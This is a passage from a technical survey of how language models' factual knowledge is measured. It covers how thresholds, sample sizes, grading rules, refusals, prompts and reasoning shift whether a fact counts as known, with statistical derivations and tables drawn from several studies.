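Many of the facts that a lenient rule adds are ones the model usually gets wrong. Kim and colleagues asked models each question in up to 30 wordings and calculated the share of wordings that led to a correct answer. Among questions that a model got right under some wordings but not others, half had a share of at most 0.17 for a Gemma model and 0.13 for a Llama model, or roughly five and four wordings out of 30. If one correct answer is enough, all the questions in this mixed group count as known, but at a threshold of 0.25, more than half of them would count as unknown.

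### When the threshold reverses a ranking

Gekhman and colleagues also list their counts separately for each of 12 relations. A stricter rule lowers the knowledge rate by different proportions for different relations, which changes their order. The paper gives only counts, so the percentages below come from dividing them.

| Question | All 10 greedy answers correct | At least 1 greedy answer correct | At least 1 of 170 answers correct |
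|---|---|---|---|
| Who is [a person] married to? | 21.6% | 41.7% | 56.3% |
| What type of music does [an artist] play? | 3.1% | 48.5% | 73.7% |
| Which country was [a work or product] created in? | 71.1% | 85.5% | 90.8% |
| What is the capital of [a place]? | 61.0% | 85.0% | 91.6% |
| Which country is [a place] located in? | 55.6% | 88.9% | 95.4% |

Under the strict rule, the share of PaLM 2-S's facts counted as known is about seven times as high for spouses as for musical genres. Under the most lenient rule, the share is 17 percentage points higher for genres. Genres already lead when a single correct greedy answer is enough for a fact to count as known. From the strict rule to the most lenient, genres rise from eleventh to fourth among the 12 relations, while spouses drop from fifth to eighth.

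The ranking of the three geographical questions also depends on the rule. The country where a place is located is the least known of the three under the strict rule and the best known under either lenient rule.

The same reversals appear in the test questions, which have different subjects, so they are unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of subjects. The share of spouses counted as known rises from 18.6% under the strict rule to 60.3% under the most lenient one, while the share of genres rises from 0.6% to 70.9%. The country of a place again moves from last to first among the three geographical questions.

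A more likely explanation is the kind of answer each question needs. A spouse is a particular person whose name is hard to guess, whereas there are few musical genres and an artist may fit several of them. A model that knows little about an artist can sometimes give the gold genre, but it will seldom do so under all ten prompts, especially as each prompt shows it different artists and genres. This would put many genre facts in the middle of the scale, and 71% of them are MaybeKnown or WeaklyKnown, compared with 35% of the spouse facts. If this explanation is right, the strict rule understates what the model knows about genres because it counts reasonable alternatives as wrong, and the lenient rule overstates it because it counts correct guesses as knowledge.

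The threshold can also reverse comparisons between models. The clearest example comes from mathematics, where a model has to work out an answer rather than simply recall it. Dragoi and colleagues trained copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several forms of reinforcement learning, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. On a set of integration problems, at a threshold of 0.2, the copy trained with a method called GRPO solved 66.0% and the copy trained with another method, PPO, solved 60.0%. At a threshold of 0.8, the PPO copy solved more, 55.7% compared with 48.7%. The average accuracies, 59.7% for GRPO and 57.9% for PPO, do not show this reversal.

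At the lenient end of the curve, a model can get credit for lucky guesses. In one set of probability problems that Dragoi and colleagues used, the test answers took only 30 different values, and the original model got every problem right at least once in 8,192 attempts. They attribute this to chance rather than reasoning. In a harder version of the test, the original model's lead at very low thresholds had largely disappeared by t = 0.025. Lucky guesses can also count as knowledge on factual questions with few plausible answers.

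A change to a model can even raise its average accuracy while lowering its lenient score. Training can make a model more reliable on problems it already solves but lose others that it used to solve occasionally. The area under the curve then grows, and the curve's left end drops. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore measures both scores on reasoning problems, with up to 256 answers per problem.

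Calderon and colleagues found crossing curves for facts. They compared 12 models with and without reasoning before the answer. For a question with correctness rate p, their measure asks whether a new set of eight answers would probably reach the threshold:

P(X ≥ ⌈8t⌉) > 0.5, where X follows a binomial distribution with eight trials and success rate p.

When p comes from eight answers, this condition holds exactly when at least a share t of those answers was correct, so the measure is the same as K(t). (The median of a binomial distribution equals its mean whenever the mean is a whole number.)

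For three models in Google's Gemma3 family, a prompt to reason step by step raised the curve at low thresholds and lowered it at high ones. The models answered more questions correctly at least once, but fewer consistently. Reasoning would therefore appear to help these models if one correct answer out of eight counted as knowledge, but to harm them if seven were required. For models trained to reason, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, the curve was higher with reasoning at every threshold, so the choice of threshold doesn't change the conclusion that reasoning helps.

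### Comparing a knowledge rate with chance

The threshold also affects whether a model counts as better than guessing. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, 198 PhD-level science questions with four options each. They asked each question 100 times and used three thresholds for passing it: at least 51 correct answers, at least 90, and all 100. They compared the share of questions passed at each threshold with 25%, the score expected from random guessing.

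| Threshold | GPT-4o, points above 25% | GPT-4o mini, points above 25% |
|---|---|---|
| At least 51 of 100 correct | 21.7 | 14.1 |
| At least 90 of 100 correct | 11.1 | 7.6 (not significant) |
| All 100 correct | 5.1 (not significant) | 4.5 (not significant) |

These figures are for the standard prompt, which tells the model how to format its answer. Both models clearly exceed 25% at the 51% threshold, but neither does at the 100% threshold.

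The 25% baseline, however, applies only to a guesser who picks one option per question and repeats it 100 times. Such a guesser has a knowledge rate of about 25% at every threshold. One who guesses afresh each time would almost never reach 51 correct answers, let alone 100, so the baseline would be close to zero. Meincke and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes repeated guesses plausible, but the models' answers still varied. The results at 100% therefore show that the models gave the right answer every time on about 30% of the questions, but not that they were merely guessing.

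The threshold also changed how much the formatting instruction appeared to help. Without the instruction, the share of questions GPT-4o passed fell by 8.6 percentage points at the 100% threshold but by only 1.5 points at 51%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o mini's share fell by 12.1 points at 100% but rose by 1.5 points at 51%, which could also be due to chance. The instruction seems to have made correct answers more consistent without increasing the number of questions the models usually got right. Meincke and colleagues conclude that researchers should justify the standard they use, and these results support that conclusion.

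### How much a larger model gains

Progress can also look very different at two thresholds. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* compares Gemma-4-12B with Gemma-4-31B, which has about 2.6 times as many parameters. The share of facts that count as known rises from 6.5% to 12.9% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 17.0% in English. But 83.1% of the facts in Arabic and 80.0% in English still count as unknown for the larger model.

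A reader can conclude from the upper boundary that the larger model knows nearly twice as much as the smaller one, or from the lower boundary that it still doesn't know most of the facts. In Arabic, the smaller model's unknown share falls from 91% among the least popular tenth of the facts to 82% among the most popular, so its overall unknown share was probably no higher than 91%. If so, the larger model's share was at most about 8 points lower, a relative reduction of less than a tenth.

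Both statements are correct. The known share rose by 6.4 percentage points, about as much as the unknown share fell, but a change of that size looks large next to a starting value of 6.5% and small next to one of around 90%. Reporting the change in percentage points at both boundaries avoids this confusion.

The threshold changes the gap between models from different families, even when the gap is measured in percentage points. At its medium reasoning setting, gpt-oss-120B knows about 14.6% of the Arabic facts, only 1.7 points more than Gemma-4-31B, but it leaves 75.2% unknown, 7.9 points less. The remaining facts, about 10% for gpt-oss-120B and 4% for Gemma-4-31B, are in the weak category. Most of gpt-oss-120B's advantage therefore consists of facts that it gets right between a quarter and three quarters of the time. The conditions also differed, because gpt-oss-120B reasoned before answering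 and Gemma-4-31B did not.

### Conclusions that hold at several thresholds

Researchers can check whether their conclusions depend on the threshold by repeating the analysis with other thresholds. Calderon and colleagues did this in their study of 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They distinguish between facts that a model has stored and facts that it knows. A fact counts as stored if the model, given the passage that originally preceded it, can either complete the passage with the fact or supply the fact in answer to a question placed after the passage. A fact counts as known only if the model passes all four questions asked without the passage, two of which ask for the fact in reverse. The threshold for each task is a correctness rate above 0.5.

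The number of tasks that a model must pass acts as a second threshold. "Stored" depends on the better of two correctness rates and "known" on the worst of four, so the rule for "known" would be stricter even if all the tasks were equally hard. At the 0.5 threshold and without reasoning, 98% of the facts counted as stored for Gemini-3-Pro but only 72% as known, and some of that gap could come from the rules alone.

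Calderon and colleagues then repeated the analysis at five other thresholds and reached the same main conclusions, although the shares changed. Even at 0.99, which requires all eight answers to be correct, the strongest models had stored nearly all the facts. Failures to recall stored facts made up a substantial part of the models' errors at every threshold, and a larger part at the stricter ones. More than 10% of the facts were known only with reasoning at every threshold. These checks support the claim that the strongest models store many facts they cannot reliably recall, but the 72% figure applies only to a threshold of 0.5 and a rule that requires all four questions.

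## How many samples the labels need, and how stable they are

A correctness rate is an estimate from a limited number of answers. If a tester repeats the test with the same model and threshold, the rate may change, and the fact may move to a different category. How often this happens depends on the number of answers and the kind of rule used to assign categories.

### "Always" and "never" with n answers

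Let p be the true rate, the share of correct answers the model would give if the tester could go on asking forever. Suppose that each answer is correct with probability p, whatever the other answers are. The number of correct answers X among n answers then follows the binomial distribution,

P(X = k) = C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. As before, all n answers are correct with probability pⁿ, and at least one is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

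A model whose true rate of correct answers on a fact is 0.9 gets ten out of ten right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), but four out of four 66% of the time. If the true rate is 0.01, the model gives at least one correct answer in 10% of ten-answer tests and in 82% of tests with 170 answers, the number SliCK uses. That fact would therefore usually be labeled unknown with ten answers but not with 170.

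A fact lands between "always" and "never" with probability

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

This is zero when n = 1, and it grows with n for every true rate strictly between 0 and 1.

| True rate | 1 answer | 4 answers | 10 answers | 170 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 88% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0% | 34% | 65% | 100% |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 0% | 4% | 10% | 82% |

Under an all-or-nothing rule, a larger sample makes the middle category bigger. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), which tests financial auditing tasks rather than facts, shows this effect. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of the tasks in a single run. Over eight runs, it passed 44% every time and 87% at least once. The middle category was therefore empty with one run, and contained 19% of the tasks with two runs, 34% with four and 43% with eight.

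In principle, this growth could continue until it covers every question in the test. At any temperature above zero, the formula for token probabilities gives every token some chance, so no answer is impossible. SliCK is an exception, because Gekhman and colleagues sampled only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, which rules out some answers. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) took up to 100 answers per question from three models, and the share of factual questions with at least one correct answer rose with the number of answers.

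But for many facts, a model gives no correct answers even in a very large sample. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) sampled 1,000 answers at temperature 1 to each of about 1,700 questions, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions covered relations whose answers are hard to guess, such as a person's spouse or a book's author. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. A fact with a true rate of 0.01 would produce 1,000 wrong answers less than once in 20,000 tests, so the true rates here must be far lower. For facts of this kind, the unknown category doesn't disappear as the sample grows, although its exact size still depends on n.

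### What a perfect or empty score leaves open

The usual measure of uncertainty for a correctness rate is its standard error, √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed rate and n is the number of answers. This formula gives zero when all or none of the answers are correct. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn that such a result does not show that the true rate is exactly 0 or 1.

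A better way to express the uncertainty is to ask how high the true rate could be before a score of zero became surprising. If "surprising" means a probability below 5%, the limit is the value of p at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For ten answers this gives 26%, for eight answers 31% and for 170 answers 1.7%. A model that gets a fact wrong in all ten answers may therefore still get it right a quarter of the time over many more answers. By symmetry, ten correct answers out of ten are compatible with any true rate above 74%.

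These limits apply to each fact separately, so they don't mean that many of the facts labeled unknown have true rates near 26%. If most facts in a test have true rates close to zero, most of the unknown labels will be right, even if each label is based on very few answers.

Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that eight answers are too few to reliably detect a true rate of correct answers of about 0.1 or less. When the rate is exactly 0.1, all eight answers are wrong 43% of the time.

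### Why fixed fractions settle

A rule based on percentages, such as the one that requires 75% correct answers for known and 25% for weak, does not drift in this way. As n grows, the observed rate approaches the true rate, and each fact settles into the category that matches its true rate. This convergence is uneven when there are few answers, because the steps between possible scores are large.

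| Answers | Correct answers for known | Correct answers for weak | Chance that a fact with p = 0.9 counts as known | Chance that a fact with p = 0.1 counts as unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | not possible | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 81% | 81% |
| 4 | 3 or 4 | 1 or 2 | 95% | 66% |
| 8 | 6 to 8 | 2 to 5 | 96% | 81% |
| 16 | 12 to 16 | 4 to 11 | 98% | 93% |

The last column falls to 66% at four answers because one correct answer in four is 25%, which is enough to label a fact weak. With eight answers, a fact needs two correct answers to get that label.

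Labels for facts near a threshold take many answers to become stable, and the label for a fact exactly on a threshold never does. With eight answers, a fact with a true rate of 0.75, which is exactly on the threshold, is labeled known 68% of the time and weak nearly all the rest. More answers only bring the split closer to 50:50.

The number of answers needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance between a fact's true rate and the threshold. To keep the chance of labeling a weak fact as known to at most 5%, a tester needs about 70 answers if the fact's true rate is 0.65, and about 250 if it is 0.70, which is half as far from the 75% threshold. The eight answers used with the 75% rule are far too few to label facts this close to the threshold reliably, but this may not matter much, since a fact at 0.70 differs little in practice from one at 0.75.

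### When answers share a prompt

These calculations assume that answers are independent, meaning that for a given true rate, the result of one answer does not help to predict the next. Milletarì and Kundu state this assumption for repeated attempts by AI agents. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks with eight attempts at each, states that its scores can be read as the chance that new attempts would all succeed only if the same assumption holds.

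Sampled answers to one fixed prompt meet the condition, because the program draws each one independently. But they measure the true rate only for that prompt. If a tester uses several prompts, as in SliCK, each prompt may have a different true rate, and answers to the same prompt will tend to be right or wrong together.

Suppose that one prompt in ten leads a model to the right answer 20% of the time and that the other prompts never do. The average rate is 2%. If 160 answers were independent, the chance of at least one correct answer would be 96%. With ten randomly chosen prompts and 16 answers to each, the chance is 64%, because a tester will often draw ten prompts that all fail. The 82% calculated above for 170 answers is therefore a best case.

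Survey statisticians meet the same problem when they interview several people from one household. If m answers share each prompt, and ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same prompt, n answers are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones for estimating the average rate. In the example, ρ is about 0.18, so the 160 answers are worth about 43. If answers to the same prompt always agreed, ρ would be 1 and the 160 answers would be worth ten. Greedy answers behave like this, which is why SliCK takes only one per prompt.

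### Repeating the whole test

*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* reports the largest direct test of label stability. The test drew eight new answers from Gemma-4-12B for each of 5,004 facts and compared the new labels with the old ones. The label stayed the same for 98.9% of the unknown facts, 93.3% of the known facts and 59.6% of the weak facts. Nearly all the changes were between weak and known or between weak and unknown. Only about one in 1,814 unknown facts became known.

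Over the whole sample, 84.7% of the labels stayed the same. But the team had deliberately included many weak facts, which are rare in the full bank. About 88% of this model's labels in the full bank are unknown and about 8% are known, so the same three figures imply that roughly 97% of all labels would stay the same in a repeat. That overall rate hides how unstable the weak labels are, since four in ten of them change.

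Most of this instability appears to be sampling noise, based on the binomial distribution. For a fact with a true rate of 0.5, the number of correct answers out of eight is typically one or two away from the average of four, and the weak category covers only two to five. Even at the true rate most likely to produce a weak label, about 0.43, a fact gets that label in only 85% of tests. If true rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a repeat test would confirm 65% of the weak labels, a little above the measured 59.6%.

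With the same even spread, only 75% of the known labels and 67% of the unknown ones would be confirmed. The measured figures are much higher, so most of these facts must have true rates close to 1 or 0, where a few unlucky answers cannot move them across a boundary. The weak category, by contrast, contains facts with middling true rates, plus some known and unknown facts that landed there because of an unusual run of answers.

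Chance errors in the labels lower the overlap between sets of known facts, but not nearly enough to explain the low overlap between models from different families, which ranges from 0.16 to 0.61. In the repeat test, the facts Gemma-4-12B knew had an overlap of 0.87 with those it knew in the first test. For unknown facts, the overlap was 0.98.

The team repeated the test on one model with the same prompts and grader, so the figures reflect only the variation from random sampling. Another tester who worded the questions differently would probably see more labels change.

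### Steady totals, unsteady labels

Chance errors in individual labels partly cancel out in a knowledge rate. Calderon and colleagues justify sampling eight answers per question by showing that such totals are stable. They resampled the answers to each question 1,000 times and each time calculated the share of facts with a correctness rate above 0.5. With eight answers, 90% of the results lay within about half a percentage point of the middle of their range. This supports their totals for 2,150 facts, but it is weak evidence that any one fact has the right label.

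*SWE-Proof* (2026), in which models resolve software issues and supply machine-checked proofs, found the same contrast over four runs on 500 tasks. The success rate in the main run was always within 0.9 percentage points of the four-run average. But for one part of the work, writing a faithful specification, about half the tasks had a moderate chance of success, and their results changed from run to run.

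### What fewer answers lose

With only one answer per fact, the correctness rate is either 0 or 1, so every fact counts as known or unknown under any of the rules and the middle category is empty. All the weakly known facts therefore get the wrong label, however good the model or the grader is.

*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* measured the loss from using fewer answers by relabelling each fact from one, two or four of its eight answers, picked at random. The figures below show how often the new labels matched the original ones, as a range over the five models.

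| Answers kept | Facts originally unknown | Facts originally known or weak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.989–0.997 | 0.57–0.79 |
| 2 | not listed by model | 0.75–0.87 |
| 4 | not listed by model | 0.88–0.94 |

For Gemma-4-12B, agreement with one answer was 0.67 on the known and weak facts. A single answer cannot show that a fact is weak, and about seven in ten of these facts are known, so the highest possible agreement was roughly 0.7. The low figure is due more to the missing weak category than to confusion between known and unknown.

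These agreement figures overstate how stable the labels from smaller samples are, because the answers kept are also part of the original eight. Four of Gemma-4-12B's answers reproduced 91% of its known and weak labels. Eight new answers would reproduce only about 83%, judging by the repeat test and the mix of labels in the full bank. A tester who collects four answers can therefore expect less stable labels than the 0.88–0.94 in the table suggests.

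In SliCK, a smaller sample means fewer prompts, still with 17 answers to each. Gekhman and colleagues recalculated the categories with fewer than ten prompts and measured the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the test questions now labelled Unknown. Accuracy was higher than on the questions labelled Unknown with all ten prompts, so the smaller samples had left more answerable facts in that category.

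Suppose a model answers a question correctly 1% of the time. If its answers were independent, the binomial formula gives an 84% chance of seeing no correct answer with one prompt (17 answers), but only an 18% chance with ten prompts. Ten may still be too few, since Gekhman and colleagues did not report results for more. They estimate that at most 3% of their Unknown labels are wrong, because the fine-tuned models answered no more than about 3% of those questions correctly. That estimate could miss facts that a model can produce only rarely, both before and after fine-tuning.

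### What the labels cost

Labelling roughly 100,000 questions with SliCK took more than 15 million answers from a single model, and Gekhman and colleagues give the computing this required as one reason they did not repeat the study on other models. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* used about 9,950 chip-hours on H100s, Nvidia processors common in AI data centres. Generating eight answers to every question took about 56 chip-hours for Llama-3.1-8B, about 310 for Gemma-4-12B, and 2,000 to 2,800 for each of the two models that reasoned before answering.

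The team proposes collecting answers in two stages to reduce the number needed. The tester first collects one answer to every question, then collects more only for the facts that do not look unknown. If a share s of the facts gets m further answers each, the average is 1 + ms answers per fact. With s = 0.12 and m = 4, this is about 1.5 answers instead of eight. The team estimates that this method reduces the number of answers by a factor of 2 to 3 for the reasoning models, where more facts go on to the second stage, and by up to about 5.6 for Gemma-4-12B. A classifier that uses the model's internal activations could replace the first stage and reduce the number further.

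A single wrong answer is good evidence that a fact is unknown in this bank. Depending on the model, 91% to 97% of the facts answered wrongly on a single try were labeled unknown under the full test. These rates are high partly because 71% to 88% of the bank's facts were unknown anyway, so this first stage would be less reliable on a set of more familiar facts.

The saving also reduces accuracy mainly in the middle category. A weak fact has between two and five correct answers out of eight, so an answer picked at random from the eight is wrong between 38% and 75% of the time. If a wrong first answer ends the test, a large share of weak facts will never reach the second stage. The two-stage budget suits someone who needs a list of unknown facts, perhaps for teaching a model to decline, but it is a poor way to find facts that are maybe known.

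A tester with a fixed budget must also choose between more answers and more facts. Milletarì and Kundu show that the variance of a model's average accuracy, as an estimate for a wider population of questions, is

(τ² + E[p(1 − p)]/n) / M,

where M is the number of questions, n the number of answers to each, τ² the variance of the true rates across questions, and E[p(1 − p)] the average of p(1 − p). More answers reduce only the second term, whereas more questions reduce both. If true rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, one answer to each of 8,000 questions would give a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, and eight answers to each of 1,000 questions would give 1.0. For average accuracy, the tester does better to ask each question once and spend the rest of the budget on new questions, but that leaves no way of telling which facts are maybe known.

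## How prompts, reasoning and grading rules change the label

Two testers who use the same model, threshold and number of answers can still put a fact in different categories. One may accept an answer that the other rejects, word the question differently, or let the model reason before it answers. These choices change the correctness rate itself, so their effect remains even when testers collect more answers to reduce chance errors.

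### Three ways to grade an answer

The strictest method is exact match, which accepts only the gold answer. Gekhman and colleagues chose it for SliCK because any answer it accepts is certain to be correct. Exact match can also reject correct answers, so they read 100 rejected answers, half from greedy decoding and half from sampling. Ninety were wrong, six were paraphrases of the gold answer, two were more detailed and two were less detailed. With a sample this small, the true share of acceptable answers among the rejected ones could be from about 5% to 18%.

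Substring match counts a reply as correct if it contains the gold answer or a listed alternative name (an alias). Pletenev and colleagues used this method. It works when the model replies in full sentences, but it can also give credit for a reply that names several candidates when only one is right.

The third method is to have another language model compare the meaning of the reply with the gold answer. Calderon and colleagues gave their judge four labels: correct, incorrect, partially correct (right, but at a different level of detail) and other (a refusal or a reply the judge cannot verify). Only the first two enter the correctness rate,

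g = c / (c + i),

where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. The remaining two labels covered less than 5% of the replies. Judges based on Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of their verdicts, though two judges can agree on the same mistake.

The table shows how the three methods would probably treat some possible answers to "Where is Benedict located?", for which the gold answer is Hubbard County, in Minnesota.

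| Answer | Exact match | Substring match | Judge with four labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubbard County | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| It is in Hubbard County, Minnesota | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| Minnesota | Wrong | Wrong | Partially correct, left out |
| I don't know | Wrong | Wrong | Other, left out |

Substring match depends heavily on its list of aliases. The gold answers in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* were originally in Arabic, so the grader rejected many correct answers in English. In a pilot with 200 facts, adding aliases raised the number of facts labelled known in English from 6 to 30. The team took aliases for 174,310 facts from Wikipedia's redirects and its links between languages, and had GLM-5.2 write others.

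Some errors remained. The team had model judges re-grade 1,080 answers from each of four models and weighted the results to match the mix of labels in the full bank.

| Model | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.3% | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 4.5% | 1.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 7.2% | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 10.7% | 2.8% | 13.4% |

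These are shares of all answers, with the judge's verdict taken as correct. For every model, most errors are right answers that the grader rejected, so the study probably understates how much the models know. It may also understate this more for some models than for others, since the total error is almost three times as high for gpt-oss-120B as for Llama-3.1-8B.

### How grading errors fill the middle category

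Suppose a grader rejects a share m of right answers and accepts a share f of wrong ones. If the model's true correctness rate is p, the tester will observe, on average,

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

The expected rate is now 1 − m instead of 1 for a fact the model always gets right, and f instead of 0 for a fact it always gets wrong. Both errors therefore move facts from the ends of the scale towards the middle.

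Strict rules are the most sensitive to right answers being rejected. If the grader rejects one right answer in 20 at random, a fact that the model always gets right has only a 60% chance of passing ten out of ten, and would become MaybeKnown if it failed. The same fact would reach six out of eight, the minimum for "known" under the 75% rule, more than 99% of the time.

The grader may wrongly reject many more than one right answer in 20. By the judge's standard, about 13% of Gemma-4-12B's answers are right, and the grader wrongly rejects 4.5% of all its answers, or roughly one right answer in three. The figure for gpt-oss-120B is similar. If these rejections were random, a fact that the model always gets right would score at least six out of eight only 47% of the time. The rest of the time, it would usually count as weak.

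Exact-match errors are probably not random. A model may vary its phrasing, answering "Punta Gorda" seven times and "Punta Gorda, Belize" three times, and exact match would make a known fact look maybe known. But if the model always uses a form that the grader doesn't recognise, the fact is labelled unknown. The team reports that this happened to many English answers before it added the aliases.

Lenient rules have the opposite weakness, because they can count wrong answers as correct. If a grader accepts 1% of wrong answers at random, a fact that the model never gets right has an 82% chance of being marked correct at least once in 170 answers. Exact match accepts no wrong answers, so it suits SliCK's rule for unknown facts.

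### When the model declines to answer

A refusal that counts as a wrong answer lowers the correctness rate even if the model could have answered. In the test by Pletenev and colleagues, the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused about 15% of the questions. If it refused the same questions under every prompt, they make up 22% of the facts labelled Unknown.

Results after fine-tuning suggest that the model could have answered some of the questions it declined. When Pletenev and colleagues trained Llama on ten new facts, 111 facts moved from Unknown to HighlyKnown. In 21% of these cases, the original model had declined to answer. This share was between 10% and 25% for all but one of the 14 fine-tuned versions they analysed. A correct answer after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model knew the fact before, but the refusal was poor evidence that it didn't.

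How often a model declines to answer can also depend on the language of the question. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Llama-3.1-8B hedged at least once on 51.5% of the facts it did not know in Arabic, but on only 5.0% of those it did not know in English. For Qwen3.6-35B the figures were 70.1% and 21.4%. Because the grading rule never accepts a hedged answer, the team checked how often hedged answers contained the gold answer. They did so for at most 0.21% of the unknown facts in any group. The check could not cover flat refusals, which contain no answer to grade.

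Calderon and colleagues leave refusals out of the calculation, which avoids counting them as ignorance but can make the label depend on very few answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer twice and declines six times. Its correctness rate is 25% if refusals count as wrong and 100% if they are left out, so the fact is weak under the first rule and known under the second. If the tester reports the refusal rate separately, readers can see which facts are affected.

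### Guesses that look like knowledge

Guessing has the opposite effect, moving a fact's label from unknown towards known. Some answers are easier to guess than others, so one remedy is to choose questions with many possible answers. For *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues drew on an earlier classification of the 24 relations in EntityQuestions. It sorts them by whether the answer is hard to guess and whether the question makes clear what kind of answer is expected, and in how much detail.

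Only four of the 24 relations met both conditions: a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label, a book's author and a person's spouse. Only two of these, the record label and the spouse, are among the 12 relations in SliCK's training data. The other ten relations in that data are easier to guess or less clearly defined, so their labels are harder to interpret.

The form of the expected answer can affect how facts are labelled. When Gekhman and colleagues asked PaLM 2-S where a place is located, with a smaller region such as a county as the gold answer, 40% of the facts were Unknown and 7% were HighlyKnown. When they asked which country a place is in, 5% were Unknown and 56% were HighlyKnown. The model may well know more about countries than about counties. But countries are also easier to guess, and asking where a place is located doesn't specify whether the answer should be a county,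 a state or a country.

A guess that the model always repeats can pass even a strict threshold if it happens to be right. After Pletenev and colleagues trained Llama on ten new facts, it began to give a few answers far too often. One of them, the French town of Alençon, appeared 9,393 times. Of the 111 facts that moved from Unknown to HighlyKnown, 27% had one of these overused answers. Testers can check for this by counting how often the model gives the same answer to questions about other subjects.

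### Example questions and wording

Whether a model answers a question correctly can depend on the solved examples in a few-shot prompt. Of the training questions that PaLM 2-S answered correctly with greedy decoding under at least one SliCK prompt, it answered just over half incorrectly under at least one other, even though all the examples came from the same relation as the question.

The examples also affect grading, because they show the model how to format an answer. One of SliCK's prompts asks for the occupation of Ron Konopka, a geneticist, after four examples whose answers are "film director", "actor", "philosopher" and "politician". A model that copies this format will reply with only an occupation, which exact match can grade. Without examples, the model is more likely to reply in a sentence, and exact match would then reject right answers.

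Rewording the question seems to matter less. Calderon and colleagues wrote two versions of each question, one close to the wording of the Wikipedia source and one in everyday language. For example, a question about the bassist who formed the band Love and Money includes the phrase "along with three former members of Friends Again" in one version and refers to these members as "the three guys" in the other. They ran 104 statistical tests across 13 models, with and without reasoning, and found no significant difference between the two versions.

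This result concerns the overall share of questions that the models passed, so individual facts could still have changed category if about as many moved up as down. Kim and colleagues found many questions that a model got right in only a few of up to 30 wordings. Together, the two studies suggest that ordinary rewording has little effect on the overall share but can change the label of a particular fact.

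The choice of paraphrases can also change the label. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of nearly 54,000 benchmark questions, with instructions to preserve the meaning. The prompt in *Hallucination-R1* (2026) instead asks for paraphrases that expose a model's weaknesses, and suggests double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language. A model that fails only on such a question may know the fact but have misread the question.

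Reversing a question has a clearer effect than rewording it. When GPT-5 answered without reasoning, 82.9% of the facts it had stored counted as known if Calderon and colleagues asked in the original direction ("Who was the bassist?"), but 74% did if they asked in reverse ("Which band did he form?"). Their rule requires a model to pass every version, so adding a reversed question can lower the knowledge rate but not raise it. The opposite is true under a rule that requires only one right answer from any version.

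### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning usually increases the share of facts that count as known. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Gemma-4-12B answered the full bank both with and without reasoning. With reasoning, its known share rose from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English, but most facts remained unknown.

More reasoning also helps, but the benefit soon levels off. The team tested gpt-oss-120B at three effort settings on a subset of 150,001 facts.

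| Effort | Average reasoning tokens | Known in Arabic | Known in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 73 | 11.5% | 21.2% |
| Medium | 359 | 14.6% | 23.2% |
| High | 1,420 | 16.1% | 22.9% |

The high-effort figures are probably too favourable. At that setting, about 16% of the questions had too few valid answers to receive a label, mainly because the model ran out of tokens while still reasoning. These questions are unlikely to be a random sample, since gpt-oss-120B reasoned about twice as long on unknown facts as on known ones at its default setting. When the team gave Gemma-4-12B more tokens for 6,000 questions that it had failed to finish, it still ran out on about half. Another 45% were unknown and only 1.3% known.

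*Thinking to Recall* reports larger gains. Gekhman and colleagues tested three models whose reasoning can be turned on or off: Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B. They asked each model 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from the four EntityQuestions relations that are hard to guess, and sampled up to 100 answers per question. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified at some values of k. If a fact counts as unknown only when every sampled answer is wrong, reasoning would therefore move many facts from unknown to maybe known.

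Part of the gain for Qwen3-32B may come from the sampling settings. With reasoning, the program drew each token from the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. Without reasoning, the cut-off was 80%, which excludes more of the unlikely answers that could raise pass@k. Gemini-2.5-Flash had the same settings in both modes, so they can't explain its gains.

The two studies' measures also differ, because the known shares for Gemma-4-12B depend on the 75% rule, while pass@100 requires only one right answer in 100. The relative gains are much closer on single-answer accuracy, which both studies report.

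| Model and questions | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B, Arabic | 8.5% | 11.9% | 40% |
| Gemma-4-12B, English | 12.0% | 15.0% | 25% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, SimpleQA Verified | 20.6% | about 28% | about 35% |
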